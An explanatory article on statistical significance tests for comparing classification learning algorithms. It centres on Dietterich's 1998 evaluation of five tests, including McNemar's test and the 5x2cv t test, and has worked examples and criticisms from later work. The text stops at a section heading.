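# Statistical tests for comparing classifiers, from Dietterich (1998) to Demšar (2006), and the criticisms they met

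## What it means to say that one learning algorithm is better

In machine learning, a classifier is a fixed function that assigns each example to one of several classes. It might label an email as junk or not junk, or identify a blood cell's type. A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes training examples with known classes and returns a classifier. Papers that propose a new learning algorithm usually report that it makes fewer errors than older ones on some data, and many add a statistical significance test to show that the difference is more than luck.

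Researchers have argued since the mid-1990s about which tests can support the claim that one learning algorithm is better than another. Two papers shaped most of this debate. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, evaluated five tests for comparing two algorithms on one dataset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, recommended tests for comparisons over many datasets. Demšar's tests treat each dataset as one observation, whereas most of the tests Dietterich studied treat each random split of a single dataset as one.

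### Classifiers, algorithms and datasets

In one of Dietterich's examples, a company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into the machine, so only that classifier's accuracy matters. In another, a company sells a mail program with a junk filter that includes the learning algorithm itself. The algorithm will train again on the messages each user flags, so the company needs to know which algorithm tends to produce good classifiers from data the company has never seen. Research papers nearly always deal with the mail company's question.

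Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the risk of a trained classifier from the risk of a learning algorithm. The risk of a trained classifier f is its expected loss on a new example, R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]. The risk of a learning algorithm A at training size n is the average risk of the classifiers it would produce from all possible training sets of that size, Rₙ(A) = E[R(fₙ)]. When a paper says "logistic regression performs well on this problem", it makes a claim about an algorithm, but the evidence is often one trained model's score on held-out data. Held-out data are enough to test the trained model, but Luo and Barber proved that any test of the algorithm that can only run it and look at the results has severely limited power unless the number of available examples is many times n.

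Claims that one algorithm is better also differ in scope. Dietterich sorted the field's statistical questions into nine, dividing them first by whether they concern a single application or many. Even if algorithm A really does beat B on a set of lung-cancer records, it may not do so on voting records or wine, and a thousand more splits of the lung-cancer data would not show whether it does. For a claim about datasets in general, the sample size is the number of datasets, which Demšar notes can be as small as five and is usually well below 30.

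### Measuring error on limited data

A classifier's score on its own training examples is a very poor measure of its quality. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the class of the most similar stored one, normally scores 100% on the examples it has stored. Researchers therefore divide the data into a training set and a test set, and count errors only on the test set.

An error rate measured on a small test set is noisy. If a classifier's true error rate is 20% and the test set holds 100 examples, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is larger than many reported improvements. Small datasets are common. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that, among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples.

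The usual remedy is to reuse the data. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the dataset into k equal parts (often ten), trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. In repeated random splitting, the researcher shuffles the data, holds out a fixed fraction for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats the process as many times as computing time allows.

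Neither method yields independent measurements. In ten-fold cross-validation the test sets are separate, but any two training sets have eight-tenths of the dataset in common. With random splits the test sets overlap as well. Eve and colleagues give the variance of the average score over K random splits as

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

where σ² is the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between the scores of two splits. The first term shrinks as K grows and the second approaches τ, so there is a floor that no amount of reshuffling can get under. More splits are still worth having. In some of Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, 20 splits gave the precision of a single split with about 11 times as many test examples.

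Cross-validation mostly measures the algorithm rather than the classifier. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that the cross-validated error estimates the average error over many training sets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. That suits a researcher who wants to compare algorithms. However, in their simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, because the standard formula ignores the correlation between folds.

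Comparisons of two algorithms are normally paired: both train on the same training sets and face the same test examples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains why with a school exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's paper may have been easier. If both sat the same paper, the ten-point gap means more. In algebra, the variance of a difference between two scores is

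Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and pairing makes the covariance positive whenever the two find the same examples hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes a case in which the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, pairing then cuts the variance in half (the paper prints a third, a slip in the arithmetic). Wang's own example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for language models. Around a score of 50%, two models must differ by 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level without pairing, and by about 8 with it.

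### Testing a difference

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is no difference. Dietterich's null hypothesis is that algorithms A and B, each trained on a randomly drawn training set of a given size, have the same probability of misclassifying a randomly drawn example. This is a hypothesis about algorithms because the training set is random as well as the test example.

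The p value is the probability, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers conventionally reject the null hypothesis when p falls below 0.05. People misread p values so often that the American Statistical Association approved a formal statement on them in January 2016. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, warn that a p value is neither the probability that the hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data. Salzberg (1997) makes the second of these mistakes in *On Comparing Classifiers*, a paper written to correct the field's statistics, where a note defines the p value as the probability that a result occurred by chance. A p value also does not measure the size of an effect, because with enough test examples, a difference too small for any user to notice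 will give a tiny p value.

A test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.05 threshold is supposed to hold its probability to 5%. A type II error is missing a difference that exists. Power is the probability of detecting such a difference, and it rises with the size of the difference and the amount of data.

The paired t test was the workhorse of the period. Take n paired differences d₁, …, dₙ, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s, and compute

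t = d̄ / (s/√n), where s² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)

Suppose ten-fold cross-validation gives these differences in error rate, in percentage points, in favour of a new algorithm: 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, −1, 1, 2, 3, −1. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.48, so t = 1.2/0.467 = 2.57. With n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, the 5% threshold is 2.26, and the researcher reports a significant improvement, with p about 0.03.

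That p value is correct only if the ten differences are independent draws from a normal distribution, and they aren't independent because the training sets overlap. Even slight dependence can cause a large error. If every pair of differences had a correlation of just 0.1, the formula would understate the standard error of the mean by a factor of about 1.45. The corrected t would be near 1.8, well below the threshold.

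This problem persists. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) studied the Lasso, a form of linear regression that shrinks coefficients towards zero. Cross-validation intervals for the error of one Lasso model were accurate, but those for the difference in error between two Lasso models with slightly different settings missed the true value far too often. The paper's theory implies that more data would not necessarily fix this.

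Rank-based tests drop the assumption of normality. They keep only the order of the results. On each dataset the best algorithm gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, and the researcher compares mean ranks. If three algorithms are truly equivalent, every order is equally likely, so the chance that one particular algorithm comes first on five independent datasets in a row is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. Nobody needs to know how the error rates are distributed to work that out, and one freakish result on one dataset cannot swamp the rest. The price is that a win by 20 points may count for no more than a win by a tenth of a point. (For two algorithms, the sign test counts wins alone, while the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test also ranks the differences by size.)

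### Many tests at once

The 5% risk of a false positive applies to each test, and papers seldom run only one. Demšar describes a typical case in which seven algorithms are all compared with each other by paired t tests, which takes 7 × 6/2 = 21 tests. If all seven are equally good and the tests are independent, the probability of no false positive is 0.95²¹ = 0.34, so the probability of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is 66%. The tests in a real study are not independent, since each algorithm takes part in six of them, so 66% is only a rough guide. The expected number of false positives is 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 whether or not the tests are independent.

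The simplest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, a pair must reach p < 0.05/21, or about 0.0024. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. That limit holds however the tests depend on one another, so Demšar's explanation, that the correction is weak because it supposes independent hypotheses, is not quite right. The correction is weak because, when tests overlap heavily, the true error rate lies well below the limit, and the researcher loses power by using a stricter threshold than necessary.

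### Practice in the mid-1990s

Salzberg's paper is a good record of how researchers were using these tools just before Dietterich's study appeared. Its main example is an unpublished study that ran 14 variations of several classification algorithms on 11 datasets and compared each with a default classifier by a two-tailed paired t test at the 0.05 level, making 154 tests in all. If there were no real differences, the expected number of "significant" results would be 154 × 0.05 = 7.7, and the chance of at least one, if the tests were independent, would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴, or 99.96%. To bring that chance down to 5%, each test would need a threshold of about 0.0003. Salzberg calls this the Bonferroni adjustment, but the formula he used, 1 − (1 − α*)ⁿ, assumes independence and is usually called the Šidák correction. For 154 tests, the two corrections give almost identical thresholds.

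Salzberg worried as much about the tests researchers leave uncounted as about those they count. A researcher who tries ten parameter settings and reports the best has run ten experiments. If 100 people separately compare two equally good algorithms, about five of them will find a significant difference at the 0.05 level, and those five will publish. Salzberg cites two surveys from the time that suggest experimental practice was lax. Flexer found that only 3 of 43 neural-network studies in leading journals had used separate data for tuning. Prechelt surveyed nearly 200 papers and found that 29% of new algorithms had not been tested on any real problem.

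Salzberg called the t test the wrong test for such designs because two algorithms compared on one dataset share test examples. This objection applies to the unpaired test, since pairing accounts for shared examples. The real problem is that results from different splits are dependent.

Salzberg recommended a binomial test instead of the t test. It excludes every test example on which the two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If the classifiers are equally accurate, each has a 50% chance of being the one that is right on any remaining example. In Salzberg's illustration, the classifiers disagree on 50 examples and A is right on 35 of them. The probability of A being right on 35 or more by chance is 0.0033 (the paper prints 0.0032), or 0.0066 two-sided, so he rejects equality. If A is right on only 30, the one-sided probability is about 10%, and he does not reject equality. His full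 procedure applies this test to cross-validated results, with all tuning done inside the training data, and adds a Bonferroni correction when there are several datasets.

He acknowledged that the test doesn't account for how large the difference is and handles only two algorithms. It also ignores how often the classifiers agree. Fifty disagreements among 100 examples give the same p value as 50 among 100,000, though in the second case the classifiers are practically the same. He also said that the Bonferroni correction will miss some real differences.

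In his own example of a study with 154 tests, being right on 35 of 50 disagreements would no longer count as significant after the correction; A would need 38. If A is truly the better classifier and is right on 60% of the disagreements, a single test at the 0.05 level detects this about 24% of the time, and the corrected test 1.3% of the time. It is hard to dispute Demšar's later judgment that the binomial test lacks power and the correction is "overly radical".

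Another weakness of the coin-toss calculation on a single train/test split is that it compares two classifiers rather than the algorithms that produced them. It treats the classifiers as fixed and accounts only for chance variation in the test examples. The p value therefore doesn't reflect the possibility that another training set might have produced different classifiers and the opposite result.

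## Dietterich's 1998 comparison of five tests

Dietterich wanted to know which tests could support a claim about learning algorithms, and not just about the classifiers they produce. He compared four existing tests and one of his own by measuring how often each indicated a difference between two algorithms that he had made equally accurate.

### Nine questions

Eight of the nine questions in Dietterich's taxonomy concern a single application. They are the combinations of three choices: whether the researcher is studying classifiers or algorithms, whether the aim is to estimate accuracy or to choose the most accurate, and whether data are plentiful or scarce.

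| What the researcher wants to know | Plenty of data | Little data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How accurate is this classifier? | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| Which of these two classifiers is more accurate? | Question 3 | Question 4 |
| How accurate are the classifiers this algorithm produces? | Question 5 | Question 6 |
| Which of these two algorithms produces more accurate classifiers? | Question 7 | Question 8 |

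Question 9, which algorithm will do better in new domains, he left for future research.

Judging classifiers and algorithms is fairly easy when data are plentiful. Held-out examples are enough to judge a classifier. To judge algorithms, the researcher can split the data into one test set and several training sets that don't overlap, then train every algorithm on each training set. The DELVE project at the University of Toronto did this for regression problems, where the output is a number instead of a class. Its analysis of variance separated the effect of the algorithm from the effects of the training set and of each test example.

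That isn't possible when data are scarce, because the algorithms need nearly every example for training. Dietterich thought that choosing between algorithms mattered most for research, because that is how researchers determine whether a new algorithm improves on the old ones. Many research datasets were too small for the DELVE approach, so he chose Question 8: given two learning algorithms and a small dataset S, which algorithm will produce more accurate classifiers from training sets of the same size as S?

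No test can directly compare two algorithms trained on all of a data set S, because the researcher must hold some examples back for testing. A researcher with 300 examples has fewer than 300 to train on. The result therefore applies to smaller training sets, and the researcher has to assume that the difference between the two algorithms changes slowly as training sets grow. Repeating the experiment with even less data gives some check on this assumption, but nobody can check it at the full size of S.

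Dietterich also assumed that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In the lecture slides *Evaluating Hypothesis and Experimental Design*, which restate much of Dietterich's paper, Riddle comments that this is almost never the case.

### Four sources of luck

One algorithm can beat an equally good one by luck, and Dietterich listed four sources of that luck. First, the test set may happen to contain more of the examples that one classifier finds easy. Second, the training set may happen to suit one algorithm. This is a particular problem for decision trees, which classify an example by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, because adding or deleting a few training examples can produce a very different tree. Third, the algorithm may itself be random, as when a neural network starts from random weights that affect the final result. Riddle gives the example of a researcher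 who tries 2,000 random starting points and finds that only one works well. Fourth, some labels may be wrong. If 5% of the test labels are random mistakes, even a perfect classifier will appear to have a 5% error rate.

A test can account for an unlucky test set and for wrong labels by using the size of the test set. To account for variation from the choice of training set and from randomness inside the algorithm, the researcher must run each algorithm several times and measure how much the results vary. Two of the five tests use a single training run, so they can't measure either kind of variation.

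### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published his test in 1947. To compare classifiers A and B with it, a researcher splits the data once, trains both on the training set, and runs both on the test set. Let n₀₁ be the number of test examples that only A gets wrong and n₁₀ the number that only B gets wrong. The test does not use examples that both get right or both get wrong.

If the two classifiers have the same error rate, n₀₁ and n₁₀ should each be about half of their total. The usual chi-square measure of the distance between observed and expected counts then simplifies to (n₀₁ − n₁₀)²/(n₀₁ + n₁₀). Counts move in whole steps while the chi-square distribution is smooth, so Dietterich used the common version with a continuity correction:

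χ² = (|n₀₁ − n₁₀| − 1)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀)

A value above 3.84 rejects equality at the 5% level. This is Salzberg's coin-toss test in approximate form.

Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, provide a recent example. They trained two image-recognition networks to sort pictures from inside the digestive tract into eight classes. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which builds up its picture from small local patches. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to each other from the start, and has 3.6 times as many parameters. On 400 test images ResNet50 was right on 375 and ViT-B/16 on 369. Both were right on 364 and both wrong on 20, which leaves 16 disagreements. ResNet50 was right on 11 of those and ViT-B/16 on 5. So

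χ² = (|11 − 5| − 1)² / 16 = 25/16 = 1.56

This is well below 3.84. The exact p value is 0.21, the probability that 16 tosses of a fair coin split 11 to 5 or more unevenly in either direction. Without the continuity correction, the approximate p value would be 0.13, so the correction is worth using. With only 16 disagreements, the test rejects equality if the split is at least as uneven as 13 to 3.

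The independence assumption is doubtful here, as Riddle would expect. Asare and colleagues found that 37 of the 400 test images had a likely near-duplicate in the training or tuning data. Removing these images did not change the conclusion (p = 0.18). However, the dataset has no patient identifiers, so they could not tell how many images came from the same person.

For Dietterich's question, McNemar's test has the same weakness as Salzberg's, since it does not account for other training sets or random starts. It also compares the algorithms on training sets much smaller than S. The endoscopy study hints at how much retraining can matter. Asare and colleagues retrained both networks, changing only one setting: they turned off label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence. The new networks each classified 375 of the same 400 images correctly, and their disagreements split 8 to 8.

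### The difference-of-proportions test

The other test that needs only one training run compares the two error rates directly. If A gets a proportion p_A of the n test examples wrong and B gets p_B wrong, then

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p = (p_A + p_B)/2

and the researcher rejects equality if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Many researchers used this test, and Dietterich admitted that he had used it himself in an earlier paper with Hild and Bakiri.

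The formula treats the two error rates as independent, which they aren't, because both classifiers are tested on the same examples. In each of two made-up comparisons on 100 test examples, A gets 40 wrong and B gets 30 wrong.

| | Both wrong | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Both right | z | McNemar's χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No errors in common | 0 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
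| All of B's errors in common | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 1.48 | 8.1 |

The difference-of-proportions test gives z = 1.48 for both comparisons and rejects the null hypothesis in neither. McNemar's test rejects it only in the second. Seventy fair coin tosses could easily split 40 to 30, but the probability that ten tosses all come up the same way is 0.2%. The difference-of-proportions test therefore fails to detect that, in the second comparison, B is right wherever A is right and on ten more examples.

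The test can also err in the opposite direction. Doubling every count in the first row gives 200 examples, with the disagreements split 80 to 60. Now z is 2.10, a significant difference, but McNemar's χ² is only 2.58. Both errors occur because the test leaves out the covariance of the two scores. This makes the standard error too large when the classifiers tend to fail on the same examples, and too small when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

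Replacing the denominator with √(n₀₁ + n₁₀)/n fixes the test. With this denominator and a continuity correction, z is the square root of McNemar's χ², so the two tests are equivalent. Dietterich included the original version in his experiments because researchers were using it and he wanted to see how much harm its false assumption did.

McNemar's test and the difference-of-proportions test can give very different results even when error rates are tiny. Raschka (2018), in *Statistical Tests and Algorithm Comparison*, compares two models with accuracies of 99.7% and 99.6% on 10,000 examples. If their disagreements split 11 to 1, McNemar's test without the continuity correction gives p = 0.004. If they split 25 to 15, it gives p = 0.11. The difference-of-proportions z is about 1.2 in both cases, far from significance. Raschka recommends the exact binomial calculation when the two counts are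 small, which gives p = 0.006 for the 11 to 1 split.

### Two t tests on repeated splits

Dietterich described the resampled t test as the most popular test in the machine-learning literature at the time. It applies the paired t test to the differences in error rate between two classifiers over repeated random splits of one dataset, typically with two thirds of the examples used for training. The paired t test requires those differences to be independent draws from a normal distribution.

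Dietterich gave two reasons why the differences between the error rates of A and B across splits are not independent draws from a normal distribution. The first is that the differences won't be normal, because the two error rates on a split depend on each other. This isn't a good reason, since two highly correlated scores can still have a normally distributed difference, and paired tests are designed to take advantage of that correlation. The second reason is serious. The splits overlap in both training and test examples, so the differences are not independent.

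The cross-validated t test takes its differences from the k folds of a cross-validation instead, so that only the training sets overlap.

Training sets that share no examples can still give correlated results if they come from the same small dataset. Dietterich illustrated this with a nearest-neighbour classifier and a dataset that has a large cluster of one class and a small cluster of the other. Suppose two-fold cross-validation puts the whole small cluster in one half of the data. When that half is the test set, the classifier gets every point in the small cluster wrong because it has never seen that class. When that half is the training set, the classifier gets some points in the large cluster wrong because their nearest neighbours are in the small one. The error rate is therefore high in both folds, whereas it is low in both if the small cluster is divided evenly.

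He also looked for this dependence in real data, using ten-fold cross-validation on a letter-recognition dataset to compare two algorithms of equal accuracy. The differences on two folds of the same cross-validation were statistically significantly correlated, but differences from two separate cross-validations on independent datasets were not.

The fifth test, Dietterich's own 5×2cv t test, repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. The two training sets within each repetition share no examples.

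### The simulation

To measure type I error, Dietterich needed pairs of algorithms that he knew to be equally accurate. He began with artificial algorithms that required no training. For each example x, he fixed the probability that algorithm A would misclassify it, and did the same for B. He then simulated each classification by a random draw with that probability.

He chose the probabilities to make false positives more likely. Algorithm A had a low error probability on one half of the population and B a high one, and on the other half he swapped them. Overall the two had the same error rate and the same variance. But a sample with a few more examples from one half than the other would make one algorithm look better, and a good test shouldn't count that as a real difference. He drew many datasets, applied all five tests to each, and counted the rejections. He repeated this for four overall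 error rates.

McNemar's test, the cross-validated t test and the 5×2cv test all had acceptable type I error rates. The difference-of-proportions test exceeded the target rate in some cases, as one would expect, because algorithms that are weak in opposite regions produce tables like the one with no errors in common.

The resampled t test was by far the worst, and its type I error rose as Dietterich added more splits. An example with made-up numbers helps explain why. Suppose classifier A misclassifies 5% of the examples in the first half of the population and 15% in the second, and classifier B does the reverse, so both have a true error rate of 10%. A researcher draws 300 examples, and 165 happen to come from the first half. On this dataset, A's expected error rate is 9.5% and B's is 10.5%.

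Every random split inherits that imbalance. With 100 test examples in each split, the measured difference has an average of 1 percentage point and a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. The t formula divides this standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits:

- With 30 splits, the standard error is 0.79 points and t is typically about 1.3, which is not significant.
- With 100 splits, it is 0.43 points and t is about 2.3, which is.
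- With 1,000 splits, t would be above 7.

The researcher is measuring the peculiarity of one sample of 300 more and more precisely, but the formula treats it as a fact about the algorithms. Anyone with enough computing time can get a significant result this way.

Adding folds to the cross-validated t test did not have this effect. More folds give more differences to average, but each difference is noisier because it comes from a smaller test set, and the two changes cancel. In the same made-up dataset, the standard error stays at about 2.5 points, and t at about 0.4, whether there are 10 folds or 100.

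Dietterich dropped the resampled t test after the simulation because it was unreliable and required a lot of computation. The simulation involved no training, however, so it could not show how overlapping training sets affect the cross-validated t test. Instead, he imitated variation between training sets by adding a random amount to both algorithms' error probabilities in each fold.

### A damaged learner

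For the remaining four tests he used two real algorithms: C4.5, Ross Quinlan's widely used decision-tree program, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Both were fast enough to repeat the experiment many times. He ran them on three datasets: an artificial problem that Kong had developed, the letter-recognition data, and medical records of Pima women, used to predict diabetes.

Nearest neighbour was much more accurate than C4.5 on the artificial problem and the letters, and C4.5 was more accurate on the diabetes data. Dietterich therefore weakened the more accurate algorithm on each problem until it was no better than the other. On the first two problems, he gave nearest neighbour bad weights for measuring distance, so that it often picked the wrong neighbour. On the diabetes data, he made C4.5 give random wrong answers at a set rate. He checked that the algorithms' accuracy matched on examples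 he had kept out of the experiment.

He had to adjust the damage three times for each dataset, once for each size of training set, because two algorithms that perform equally well at one size may not at another. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the data, 5×2cv trains on half, and his McNemar and difference-of-proportions tests trained on two thirds.

On real data, only the ten-fold cross-validated t test exceeded the intended type I error rate. Its rate was up to twice that level, so a test at the 5% level could give false positives about 10% of the time, though this was still far better than the resampled t test. The difference-of-proportions test, which had failed in the simulation, had an acceptable error rate. Dietterich suspected that most algorithms make most of their errors near the boundary between classes, and so tend to fail on the same examples. If so, opposite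 weak regions are rare in practice, and the simulation was a harder case for this test than real problems are.

The good result for McNemar's test is more surprising, because the test ignores variation between training sets. Its type I error never exceeded the target in any experiment, artificial or real. Small test sets are probably part of the reason. Suppose two algorithms are equally accurate on average, their classifiers disagree on 20% of examples, and the gap in their accuracy varies between training sets with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 100 test examples, the noise from the test set alone has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The variation between training sets adds almost nothing to this, so a nominal 5% test has a true type I error of about 5.6%.

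With 10,000 test examples, the noise from the test set shrinks to 0.45 points, but the noise from training does not shrink. Under the same assumptions, a test that ignores the training noise would give a false positive about 42% of the time. Dietterich studied small datasets, so his results don't show that McNemar's test is safe for comparing algorithms on large ones. In Raschka's example with 10,000 test examples, an 11-to-1 split is good evidence that one trained model is better than the other. But the gap between them is only a tenth of a percentage point, and training both again might well reverse it.

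### Power

A test that never rejected anything would have no type I errors, so Dietterich also measured power. He did this by repairing the damaged algorithm a little at a time. If ε_C is C4.5's error rate and ε_N is that of undamaged nearest neighbour, he set the target for the damaged version at

ε_target = ε_C − λ(ε_C − ε_N)

With λ = 0 the two algorithms perform equally well, and with λ = 1 nearest neighbour is undamaged. Dietterich used the same λ for every training set size, so the damaged algorithm's learning curve lay a fixed fraction of the way between the two original curves. For the diabetes data, he varied C4.5's rate of random errors instead.

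The cross-validated t test had by far the most power. The 5×2cv test came next, slightly ahead of McNemar's test, and the difference-of-proportions test did poorly, as expected when classifiers share most of their errors. These results overstate the advantage of the cross-validated t test, because a test that rejects too readily when there is no difference will also reject more often when there is one. A fair comparison would first have raised the t test's threshold until its type I error fell to 5%. Dietterich did not do this, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage would remain.

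None of the tests with acceptable type I error was very sensitive. On the letter-recognition data, even when the algorithms' error rates differed by 10 percentage points or more, these tests detected the difference only "about one third of the time". A nonsignificant result from one of them on a small dataset was therefore weak evidence that the algorithms were equally accurate.

This makes one piece of his advice doubtful. He recommended the cross-validated t test to anyone who wants to be confident that two algorithms do not differ, because it is the least likely to miss a difference. That is true among the four tests, but failing to reject equality is weak evidence for equality unless the test's power is high, and the power depends on the size of difference that would matter.

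Asare and colleagues handled this better. They decided that accuracy differences below 3 percentage points were of no clinical importance, and then asked whether their data could rule out anything larger. The 400 test images could not, although McNemar's test had found no significant difference. The 90% confidence interval for ResNet50's advantage ran from 0 to 3.25 points. They then ran five-fold cross-validation over all 4,000 images, having fixed the 3-point margin beforehand. This time the disagreements split 178 to 161, and the interval ran from −0.33 to 1.18 points, comfortably inside the margin. (The interval treats the 4,000 predictions as independent, although they come from five pairs of networks with overlapping training sets, so it is probably somewhat too narrow.)

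### What he recommended

Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when researchers can run each algorithm only once. It was the only single-run test with acceptable type I error throughout. When they can run each algorithm ten times, he recommends 5×2cv, which has slightly more power and directly measures the variation due to the choice of training set.

Dietterich said that nobody should use the resampled t test. He also saw no justification for the uncorrected difference-of-proportions test, even though it had passed on real data, because McNemar's test takes the same computation and doesn't falsely assume independence. He allowed the ten-fold cross-validated t test where missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one. That might be true for a researcher who is screening many ideas and will retest the promising ones, but it isn't for most published claims that a new algorithm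 is better.

Dietterich called the five procedures "approximate, heuristic tests" and his conclusions tentative, because they came from two learning algorithms and three datasets. His own 5×2cv test relies on several independence assumptions that he knew were false. The case against the resampled t test is the strongest part of the paper, since it follows from arithmetic as well as from experiment. The small advantage of 5×2cv over McNemar's test is much less certain, because another pair of algorithms could easily have reversed it.

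He also said that none of the tests answers Question 8, because all of them train on fewer examples than S contains. His experiments could not show how much this matters, because he adjusted the damage separately for each size of training set so that the two algorithms were equal at the size each test used. In practice, a flexible algorithm may lose to a simple one when trained on 150 examples and beat it when trained on 300. Given 300 examples, the 5×2cv test trains on 150 at a time, so it would favour the simple algorithm. The measured type I error rates would not reveal that this was the wrong choice for someone training on all 300.

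## The 5×2 cross-validation test and Alpaydın's correction

Dietterich developed the 5×2cv t test after investigating why the t test on k-fold cross-validation sometimes gave t values that were far too large. With synthetic data, he could give each fold a training set that shared no examples with the others, and compare the results with those of ordinary cross-validation. Overlapping training sets made the variance of the differences look slightly too small, but the larger problem was that the mean difference was occasionally far off. When he replaced the mean in the numerator with the difference from one fold, the t values became well behaved, so he used a single difference in the numerator of the new test.

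### From ten differences to one t value

The researcher splits the dataset at random into two halves, trains algorithms A and B on one half, tests both on the other, and subtracts B's error rate from A's. Swapping the halves gives a second difference. Doing this for five random splits gives ten differences, pᵢ₁ and pᵢ₂ for i = 1 to 5, and requires training each algorithm ten times.

Each repetition also gives an estimate of the variance. With p̄ᵢ as the mean of the two differences,

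sᵢ² = (pᵢ₁ − p̄ᵢ)² + (pᵢ₂ − p̄ᵢ)²

The test statistic is the very first difference divided by the square root of the average variance:

t = p₁₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5)

Here is a made-up example in which A makes more errors than B every time.

| Repetition | First difference | Second difference | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
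| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The variances sum to 0.0016, so the denominator is √(0.0016/5) = 0.0179 and t = 0.04/0.0179 = 2.24. The 5% threshold is 2.571, so the researcher does not reject equality.

That threshold comes from the t distribution with five degrees of freedom. A t variable is a standard normal variable divided by the square root of X/k, where X is an independent chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single difference. If the algorithms are equally accurate, p₁₁/σ is roughly standard normal. Each sᵢ²/σ² is roughly chi-square with one degree of freedom, because the two deviations from the mean sum to zero. The five add up to a chi-square variable with five degrees of freedom, and σ cancels in the ratio.

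### Why two folds, five repetitions and one numerator

Only two-fold cross-validation gives training sets that share no examples. With three folds, any two training sets share half their examples. Two folds also give the largest test sets, which matters because the numerator of the test statistic is a single measured difference.

Dietterich first tried a single repetition, but the variance estimate was very noisy and often zero, so he averaged the estimates from several. In exploratory runs, using either fewer or more than five repetitions raised the type I error. He suggested that the variance estimate is noisy with too few repetitions, and that the dependence between repetitions becomes a problem with too many. He left open whether five is the best number.

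His reason for the single numerator is less convincing. He wrote that the mean tends to overestimate the true difference because the folds are correlated. But correlation makes an average less precise than the ordinary t formula assumes, without biasing it, and that loss of precision is enough to explain what he saw. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers the case in which a result depends only on which examples are in the test half, so that results from different repetitions have a correlation of one half. If that holds for the ten differences, they contain no more information about the mean than two independent ones would, and the ordinary formula understates the standard error by a factor of three.

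An ordinary paired t test on the ten differences in the table gives t = 5.75, with p below 0.001. Dividing t by three reduces it to 1.9. Dietterich's version avoids this problem because its numerator is a single difference, which has standard deviation σ however the repetitions are correlated, and its denominator estimates σ. However, the other nine differences contribute nothing to the estimate of which algorithm is better.

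### The assumptions he knew to be false

The derivation assumes three kinds of independence, and Dietterich said none of them holds. It also treats an error count as normally distributed, which is harmless unless the test set is tiny.

The test assumes that the two differences within a repetition are independent. But both come from the same small dataset with the training and test halves swapped, so an awkward split can affect both, as in Dietterich's example of the nearest-neighbour classifier and the small cluster. A positive correlation ρ makes the two differences more alike, which shrinks the variance estimate and inflates t by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.2 makes t about 12% too large.

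The test also assumes that the five variance estimates are independent, although all five come from the same data. Dietterich's experiments suggested that this was the least troublesome of the assumptions. Algebra in Wang, Li and Li's *Choosing Between Two Classification Learning Algorithms* (2017) helps explain why. Each variance estimate depends only on the gap between the two differences in its repetition. If every pair of differences from separate repetitions has the same covariance, these terms cancel in the covariance between two gaps, so the gaps are uncorrelated.

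The remaining assumption is that the numerator is independent of the denominator. In an ordinary t test on normal data, the two are provably independent. Here p₁₁ is one of the two numbers that produce s₁², so an unusually large first difference tends to enlarge the denominator as well, which makes extreme t values less likely. In the table, for example, the repetition that contains 0.05 supplies half of the total variance. When Dietterich plotted values of the statistic for two equally accurate algorithms, they followed the t distribution with five degrees of freedom fairly well but were less extreme in the tails.

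Dietterich could make the test fail on simulated data by letting the error rates vary wildly from one repetition to the next, which makes the variance estimate unreliable. He did not see this on realistic data, but he advised anyone using the test to check the ten pairs of error rates before trusting the result.

### The same ten numbers, different verdicts

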